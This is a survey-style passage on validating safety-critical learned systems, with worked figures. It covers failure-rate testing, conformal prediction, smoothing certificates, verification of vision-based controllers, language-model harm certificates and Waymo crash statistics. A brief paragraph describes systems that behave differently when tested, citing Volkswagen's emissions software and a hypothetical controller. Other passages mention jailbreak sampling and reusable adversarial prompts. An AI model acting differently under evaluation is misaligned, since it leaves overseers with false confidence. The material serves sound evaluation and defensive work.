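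They also examine two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required time drops to 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, so there is little idle time to skip.

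Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without failure, the chance of at least s more hours without failure is t/(t + s). A 50% chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion such hours first, unless the observer already had good reason to expect that reliability. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

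Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their original message was still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results were then open to doubt because the test equipment, or the program that decides whether each run passed, might be faulty. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

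### What prior evidence can add

Prior evidence can shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

In their main example, the claim is that a self-driving car causes no more than p = 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets an engineering target ε that is 100 times lower. The least favourable distribution puts the remaining probability at p itself, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the car meets the claim are

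θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If the prior probability θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, and 69 million failure-free miles are enough to roughly double them. If θ is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the car must drive 476 million failure-free miles. The rule of three, which ignores prior beliefs, gives 275 million.

The strong belief therefore replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and someone has to justify it, for instance by verifying a simple emergency-braking system that backs up the network. These beliefs also can't support any claim stricter than the target ε, no matter how long the system runs without a failure.

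*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a single failure can permanently remove such confidence. The paper studies a monitor that allows or overrides a vehicle's planned action, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose the assessor's evidence limits the total failure rate but doesn't exclude a monitor that never raises false alarms. The least favourable distribution may then place all the probability that the monitor is reliable on the case where it never raises false alarms. If so, one false alarm reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor whose log records the failure but not its type could wrongly conclude that a modest amount of further testing is enough.

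Doubt about whether the trials are independent similarly weakens the confidence that testing can support. In the paper's example, the worst-case confidence rises with the number of clean trials, then falls back towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run starts to look like evidence that conditions stayed easy throughout, and a bad monitor could also succeed under easy conditions.

### Conformal prediction

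Tests can also bound the size of an error. Suppose the delivery vehicle estimates its distance to the nearest pedestrian, and engineers measure the error in 199 cases kept out of training. They allow a 5 per cent chance that the next error exceeds the bound. Conformal prediction then uses the 190th smallest error, say 0.8 metres, as the bound, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 200 errors, old and new, is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to take each of the 200 ranks. With probability 190/200 it is among the 190 smallest and so doesn't exceed the bound. This holds however bad the network is, because a worse network gets a larger bound.

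Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that this 95 per cent is an average over both the calibration sample and the new case. Once the engineers have their 199 errors, the true coverage is fixed, but they don't know what it is. Across possible samples, it follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution, with a mean of 95 per cent. Nearly half of all samples give less than 95 per cent, and about one in 26 gives less than 92 per cent. A larger sample narrows this spread. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the standard guarantee doesn't control coverage for an unlucky sample.

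Average coverage can also hide failures concentrated in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that are always right for 90 per cent of people and always wrong for the other 10 per cent, which still meet a 90 per cent coverage guarantee. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee that coverage for every individual input, but engineers can calibrate separately for groups they choose, such as day and night, if they have enough data for each.

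At ten images a second, a 5 per cent allowance means an error beyond the bound every two seconds on average. For an allowance of one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration errors, and with that many, the bound would be the largest of them. Bounds on whole trajectories use a different calculation.

### Probabilities that are right on average

Even a well-calibrated network can be badly wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets 100,000 crossings where the network gives a probability of 0.001 that someone is there, and 100 of them are occupied, as calibration requires. Suppose also that 99,000 of these crossings are in daylight, with 10 occupied, and 1,000 are at dusk, with 90 occupied. The true probability at dusk is then 9 per cent, and a vehicle that relies on the network's estimate will drive into those 90 crossings while someone is there.

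Rescaling the outputs doesn't fix this, because the network gives the same number in both cases. A network can be calibrated without distinguishing the cases. If one crossing in ten is occupied, a network that always outputs 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help identify which crossings are occupied.

Once engineers suspect a problem at dusk, they can check dusk separately, then rain at dusk, then grey coats in rain at dusk, but each group needs its own sample. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 dusk crossings with this output, all empty, to support the figure of 0.001 at dusk.

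### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to prove that small changes to an image don't alter its label. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common label. *Position* (2025), a paper which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the usual formula for the certified radius:

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

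Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the top label's probability, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula holds for any network, because moving the image by a distance r only moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, all the copies with another label lie on the far side of a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The top label keeps its majority until the centre reaches that boundary, after moving 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16.

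This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.16, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, allows each number to change by about 5 levels out of 255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows each number to change by less than one level.

The network's probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate can be wrong. If every noisy copy gets the same label, 688 copies are enough to show that p₁ is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Certifying larger radii takes many more. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1 per cent. The paper describes even that rate as too high for security-critical uses. It instead uses networks, at up to billion-parameter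 scale, whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so their certificates have no sampling error.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the radius as the sum of all the changes to an image. With networks trained on noisy images, the best of these methods certified the correct label for 69.8 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at a radius of 3. Without such training, no method got above 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The paper's own method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, and is nearly ten times as fast. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing from classifiers to models that answer in text.

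The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so a vehicle that relies on the certificate has to run the vote while driving.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Some failures are so rare that even a simulator would seldom produce one. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator, then weights the failures to correct for this. If a situation x has probability P(x) in normal use and Q(x) in the simulation, each failure in x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures.

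Suppose the delivery vehicle risks a collision only when a child runs out from behind a parked van while the lens is dirty. A child runs out at one crossing in 10,000, and the lens is dirty at one in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide at one crossing in ten million. Engineers simulate only such crossings and see 100 collisions in 1,000 runs. They weight each run by one in ten million, so they estimate one collision per 100 million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs to produce one collision on average.

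The estimate relies on the simulator in three places. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate. If lenses get dirty mainly on the streets where children play, the two conditions aren't independent and multiplying their probabilities is wrong. And if the vehicle also fails when low sun reflects off wet tarmac, which the simulator doesn't include, the method will count none of those failures. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need validated simulation models, which have to come from data about the real street.

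### Certificates for robot policies

Most robot policies are tested in far too few real trials to support any claim about rare failures. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. The survey also cites an example by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which two policies were run 20 times each. One succeeded 18 percentage points more often, but there was more than a one-in-ten chance that it was actually the worse policy.

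Engineers can use simulation to supplement a small number of real trials if they measure the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. They estimate the real score by taking the average simulated score and adding the average difference, real minus simulated, in the paired scenes. If the simulated scores average 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.05 lower on the pairs, the estimate is 0.65. The simulator's bias cancels, and the confidence interval is valid for any sample size.

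Researchers tested how well a robot arm that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. They estimated that matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over 25 per cent more real trials.

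The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes go badly. In this experiment the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, it was 0.59 with one set of starting positions, and the method needed just over 20 per cent fewer trials. With another set the correlation was about zero, and simulation didn't help.

Engineers can also save trials by stopping early, but ordinary tests become invalid if someone keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a sequential test that allows for repeated checking and needs up to 70 per cent fewer trials than a fixed-size test to tell which of two policies is better. These methods reduce the number of trials needed to measure average performance, but an interval 0.16 wide is far too wide to support a claim about one failure in a million.

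### Certificates for language models

A language model usually draws each token at random from probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) first applies ordinary sampling to a single prompt. If none of n answers is harmful, the paper's 99 per cent upper bound on the probability of harm is about 5.3/n, a stricter version of the rule of three. In that case the lower bound is zero, so the test can't show that the model is dangerous. The paper's example prompt gave no harmful answers at a lower randomness setting and four at a higher one.

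Language models allow a better method, because anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a particular answer. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound, free of sampling error, on the probability of a harmful answer. They guide the search with a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies harmful answers. If the pattern is misleading, they find fewer harmful answers, so the bound is weaker but still correct.

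*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of an acceptable answer from above and below. If the search has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.6 and violations with a total of 0.3, unfinished answers make up the remaining 0.1, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The search always extends the most likely unfinished answer next.

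They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, the program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling-based verifier did. They then drew adversarial contexts at random from a distribution and checked each one. For every model and task, at least 42 per cent of the contexts in that distribution are risky, with 95 per cent confidence.

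Proving safety this way is harder than proving danger. To show that 99.9 per cent of answers are acceptable, the search must resolve at least 99.9 per cent of the probability, and long answers spread that probability over an enormous number of texts. *Lumos* (2025) illustrates the precision available from small samples. It tested ten requests, each with 50 random jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards). For the small model Qwen3-4B, the certified probability of a safe answer was at least 0.54 for seven requests and at most 0.21 for the other three.

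All these certificates depend on the person or model that labels the answers. If a judge flags 80 per cent of harmful answers and 2 per cent of harmless ones, and flags 3 per cent overall, the true rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3 per cent. The 80 and 2 per cent figures come from human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models with imperfect judges, warns that biases in those labels carry over into the certificate, and advises against relying on such certificates alone where the stakes are high.

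### When the future differs from the tests

The sampling assumption most commonly fails through distribution shift, such as when the vehicle moves to a new city or winter comes. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, the failure probability per trial can rise by at most d. A distance of 0.001 hardly affects a conformal bound with 95 per cent coverage, since coverage is still at least 94.9 per cent. But the same distance weakens a failure-rate bound of one in a billion to about one in a thousand, because the vehicle could now encounter, in one trial in a thousand, a situation in which it always fails.

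A limit on ratios is more useful for rare failures. If no situation is more than ten times as common in the new city as in the old one, the failure rate there is at most ten times as high. But no such limit exists if the new city has snow and the old one had none.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles a car needs when it moves to a second city. In their example, the car has already driven 69 million clean miles in the first city, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong belief about the engineering target applied only to the first city.

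A software update also causes a distribution shift, even on the same streets, because the new controller brakes and steers differently and so encounters different situations. Certificates for safety filters have a similar limit. Each certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) holds for one distribution of prompts and for the models that wrote the answers, and replacing those models changes the filter's inputs.

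Adversarial inputs break the assumption in another way, because someone chooses them. A coat pattern that hides its wearer from the network might occur by chance once in a trillion crossings. Sampled tests would not find it, and it would rightly add almost nothing to the failure rate. Once somebody prints the pattern on a coat, that rate no longer predicts how often the network will fail. Testing with simulated attackers helps only to the extent that real attackers resemble them. If 1 per cent of a certain kind of prompt defeats a language model, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

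A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed by regulators in 2015, detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. A learned controller could do the same without anyone intending it, for example if every test vehicle carried a safety driver and the network had learned to brake earlier with the extra weight on board. More trials of the same kind would only make the engineers more confident in a wrong estimate. They would have to remove the differences that the system can detect, or sample ordinary deliveries.

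## Combining proofs with measured sensor error

Nobody has a formula for how the camera in the closed loop turns a street scene into pixels. The image depends on people's coats, shadows, dirt on the lens and everything else in view, so one state of the world can produce countless images.

Researchers use four kinds of substitute for the real sensor in their proofs. They train a network to generate the images and treat it as the camera, or they assume that the perception error never exceeds some limit. Others write a contract that states how far the estimate may be from the true value in each state, or replace the camera and perception network together with a table of measured error rates. Each proof applies to the substitute, so extending it to the real system requires evidence that the substitute behaves like the real sensor.

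### An image generator as the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a light aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network takes an image from a wing camera and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a generator, a network that turns the aircraft's position p, its heading θ and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. Joining the generator to the perception network leaves the verifier with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They split the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering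 angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points outwards, and that it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

To make the proof possible, Katz and colleagues reduced the original images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*). They also replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

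To see how much the generator missed, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. But all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after seeing odd-looking images at the extremes in early results. That was reasonable, but it means the images the proof covers depend on the engineers' judgement.

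Later work has moved to emergency braking in a driving simulator, where a car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and left 38 per cent of them unresolved. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved every cell with the same greyscale generator, in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Most of those collisions were unavoidable, because full braking in the model is about 7.9 metres per second squared and no controller could stop in time from 31.5 per cent of the starting states.

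Researchers disagree about the generator's extra inputs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* drops them, so each state has only one image, which avoids spurious variation and makes the proof easier. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model does not represent changes in light or weather. They keep a few extra inputs but tie each to a physical quantity, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. Their colour generator has 29,000 parameters and reproduces unseen simulator frames better than an earlier generator with 3.86 million. They have so far resolved over 80 per cent of the cells with it, using a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces.

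### An assumed worst-case error

If the perception error has a known limit, the proof doesn't need images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the error as the move of an opponent trying to crash the vehicle.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis assigns a value V to each state. V is the smallest distance to the unsafe set along the path that the opponent can force, and it is negative if the path enters that set. A state is safe if its V is positive. A computer calculates V on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the run. The usual version assumes that the controller sees the true state x. Lin and colleagues fix the controller π in advance and let it act on x + e, where e is the error. At each grid point, the opponent then picks the permitted e that minimises

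∇V(x) · f(x, π(x + e))

which is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. If π is a network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound its commands over all permitted errors and let the opponent choose any command within the bounds. The result is still sound, but more pessimistic.

They applied this to the taxiing aircraft with a different pair of steering gains. They chose limits that contained a given share of the perception errors on a set of simulator images. With limits that contain up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that contain 99.7 per cent, it runs off the runway in the worst case, although other steering gains remain safe.

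The remaining 0.32 per cent matters because a run contains many images. If the aircraft took ten images a second and the errors were independent, 47 per cent of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. The aircraft would probably stay on the runway in most of those runs, since one bad estimate rarely steers it off, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Worst-case analysis finds failures that random testing misses. For a model of a lunar rover, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, but the simulations missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. A comparable tool that tracks sets of states produced an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. The drawback of their method is that it needs a grid, which grows quickly with the number of variables. The aircraft model has three variables with 101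 grid points each, or about a million points in total, and each additional variable would multiply that by 101.

### Perception contracts

A single error limit for all states is wasteful, because a controller can tolerate large errors in some places and not in others. A perception contract sets the limit state by state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it using a set R of safe states and, for each state x, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has two conditions:

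- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment covered, the real estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, acting on any estimate in M(x) leads to another state in R.

If both correctness and conformance hold, a vehicle that starts in R never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics alone, but they have to measure conformance because it involves the camera.

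In the lane-keeping example, the delivery vehicle moves from x to 0.5x − 0.5e if its measurement error is e. Let R be all positions within 1 metre of the centre. The vehicle stays in R whenever the size of e is at most 2 − |x|. So the estimate may be 2 metres out at the centre of the lane but only 1 metre out at the edge of R. A larger error there could put the estimated position on the wrong side of the centre, and the vehicle would then steer further out.

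*VISION-SLS* (2026) uses calibrated error bounds that grow where something blocks the camera's view, and plans paths with wider margins there. In its driving test, a car viewed by an overhead camera stayed within the computed sets despite a nearly opaque patch in the middle of the scene, while a controller that did not account for the errors violated its constraints.

Miao and colleagues use a contract to correct perception while the vehicle drives. The software has only an estimate of the state, so they compute the set of true states that could have produced that estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If the car ahead appears to be 20 metres away but could be anywhere from 14 to 23, the controller brakes as if it were 14 metres away.

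Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With two standard networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for lanes, the nine runs in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and added only 2.8 per cent to the average journey time. Miao and colleagues proved that it always works if the true state lies in the inferred set. But they had learned those sets from 5,000 examples, and on new data the sets contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. In the logs of all 12 runs that still failed, the true state had fallen outside the set.

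### A table of confusion rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. They counted how often it was wrong on 11,108 images and did not try to model images or bound errors. They sorted the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three. Of 7,035 images taken while the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet put 67.5 per cent in the correct heading class, 30.4 per cent in the class for one side and 2.1 per cent in the class for the other.

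These rates replace both the camera and the network. For example, when the modeled aircraft points straight ahead, a random draw gives "straight" with probability 0.675. Combined with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, the rates form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. PRISM, a standard tool for such chains, calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

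The weak point is estimating probabilities from counts. TaxiNet classified none of 2,101 images of a turn to one side as a turn to the other, so the model assigns that error a probability of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for limited data, but they left out transitions they had never observed, and their analysis couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

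The model also treats each error as independent of the previous ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that checks the network's internal activity, rejects suspicious images and takes another, and stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so in the model the probability of ten consecutive rejections is about one in 30 million. On a real taxiway, whatever caused the first rejection would probably affect the next nine images too.

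In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Over 40 steps from a good starting position, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line was 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. Using a single table of classification results pooled across both conditions gave 30.7 per cent, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

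### One bound for a whole run

Conformal prediction can supply error limits with a stated confidence, but a run contains many errors and the limits have to hold for all of them. The simplest remedy is to share out the allowance. If a run of 100 steps may break its limits with probability 5 per cent, each step gets 0.05 per cent, or 0.0005. With N calibration runs, the limit for a step is the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − 0.0005), rounded up. That rank must not exceed N, so

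(N + 1) × 0.0005 ≥ 1, which gives N ≥ 1,999

With fewer runs the limit is infinite.

Taking the largest error from each run avoids the division. A finite limit at 95 per cent confidence then needs only 19 runs, and the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole runs. But the same limit applies at every moment of the run, so it has to be large enough for the worst one.

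Geng and colleagues divide the space of states instead of time. They write the network's output as

y(t) = g(x(t)) + v(t)

where g(x) is the true quantity, such as the vehicle's position, and v is the error. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the states into M regions and give region i a share αᵢ of the total allowance α.
2. For each calibration run, record the largest error that occurs while the vehicle is in region i.
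3. Use conformal prediction on these maxima to get a limit ηᵢ that a new run exceeds in that region with probability at most αᵢ.
4. Run a reachability analysis in which the error may take any value up to ηᵢ whenever the state is in region i.

The chance that any error in a run exceeds its limit is at most α, the sum of the shares. If none does, the reachable sets contain the entire path. When α is 5 per cent, split into seven equal shares, a finite limit for each region requires only 139 runs that visit it, however long the runs are.

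An evolutionary search chooses the boundaries and, in one version, the shares. It favours tight limits in regions that the vehicle visits often or early, because early errors have the most time to grow. Geng and colleagues use separate runs for the search and for calculating the limits, because reusing the same runs would make the limits look better than they are.

### The mountain car and the racing car

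They tested the method at 95 per cent confidence on two systems, using 4,000 runs for each and keeping 2,000 of those for testing. The first system is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to drive back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 greyscale image, and another chooses the thrust. They used 500 of the other 2,000 runs to choose regions and 1,500 to set the limits.

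The second system is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. The car uses 21 laser distance readings instead of a camera, and steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of its estimated error. Here the split was 1,000 and 1,000. The comparison method, by Cleaveland and colleagues, lets the limit vary with time. The table gives its best result by set size for each system.

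| System | Limits vary by | Total size of reachable sets | Closest approach to a wall | Computing time | Test runs within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 90 steps | State, 7 regions | 4.360 | – | 256 h | 95.2% |
| | State, 4 regions | 5.254 | – | 111 h | 95.2% |
| | State, 2 regions | 9.496 | – | 96 h | 95.2% |
| | Time | 5.508 | – | 48 h | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 50 steps | State, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 h | 97.5% |
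| | State, 8 regions | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211 h | 97.4% |
| | Time | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 196 h | 94.6% |

For the mountain car, using seven regions makes the sets 21 per cent smaller, but they take more than five times as long to compute. Using two regions gives much worse results than limits that vary with time. For the racing car, the sets are almost the same size, and the proven clearance increases by about a centimetre. The state-based limits also held in more than the required 95 per cent of the racing car's test runs, so they are still looser than necessary.

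The long computing times come from branching. When a reachable set straddles two regions, or includes states where the racing car would steer left and others where it would steer right, the verifier has to follow each case separately. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches once there are more than 300. Lowering this limit to 100 roughly halves the time needed to verify five seconds of the racing car's driving, to 109 hours, without reducing the proven clearance. Lowering it to 25 cuts the time to 49 hours but also reduces the proven clearance to 9 centimetres.

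Geng and colleagues trained the mountain car's perception network on sharp images and ran it on blurred ones, which they describe as a test under distribution shift. But they calculated the limits from blurred runs as well. The experiment shows that the method can give valid limits for a network used in conditions it wasn't trained for. It doesn't test what happens if the blur appears only after calibration.

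### The guarantee with all its conditions

For the delivery vehicle, the result of such an analysis would read as follows:

If none of the reachability tool's sets overlaps an occupied crossing during the first T steps, the probability that the vehicle enters an occupied crossing in those steps is at most 5 per cent, averaged over the possible calibration samples and new runs. This bound assumes that the tool is sound, that the vehicle moves as the equations describe, and that the camera, perception network and controller are the same as in the calibration runs. It also assumes that the new run's starting state and sensor errors come from the same distribution as those of the calibration runs. Finally, it assumes that the calibration runs are independent of each other and of the choice of regions, and that their records of the true state are accurate.

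A five per cent risk is far too high on a street. Lowering it to one in a million would take at least 6,999,999 calibration runs through each of seven equal regions.

The condition on sensor errors does not hold in fog if the calibration runs took place in clear weather. Including a few foggy runs may not help, because if they make up 1 per cent of the total, the vehicle could fail in all of them and still stay well within its 5 per cent failure limit. Engineers can calibrate for fog separately, and Watson and colleagues give a rule for weather that changes in an unknown order. Suppose the vehicle fails in each stretch of driving, foggy or clear, with probability at most ε, and ends each successful stretch in a state where the same bound applies to the next. The probability that it fails at some point in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 3 per cent and ten stretches, that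 is 26 per cent. Because ε must be the bound for the worst weather, engineers still have to collect runs in fog as thick as any the vehicle will meet.

If the engineers replace the camera, they need new calibration runs to measure its errors, but the physics stays the same. If the new error limits are no larger than the old ones in any region, the old reachable sets remain valid and the engineers don't have to repeat the 200-hour calculation. If the proof had used an image generator in place of the camera, they would have to retrain the generator and verify the whole loop again.

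Changing the controller changes the reachable sets, and it also changes the sensor errors because the vehicle visits different places at different speeds. In the cruise-control experiments, one controller failed in nine of 15 runs in fog and rain and another failed in none, although both used the same perception networks and the same correction. With a perception contract, engineers need to prove only the correctness condition again after changing the controller, provided that conformance holds in every state in R and not only in those that the old controller visited.

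## Operating records of deployed systems

A deployed system meets conditions that were missing from its models, simulators and calibration runs. Its operating record can therefore expose false assumptions, if it includes counts of both failures and opportunities for failure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes an unusually detailed record of this kind.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

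According to Waymo's published safety figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the approximate number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column gives 95 per cent Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
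|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The human figures come from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them by where in each city its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. The human benchmark also varies widely between cities. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

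Waymo calculates the human crash rate by counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the human population, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one car from Waymo's fleet. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make a driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

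For injuries, the correction for unreported crashes matters more than sampling error. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

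The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers would require an estimate of how many miles those drivers travel, which is hard to get. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day.

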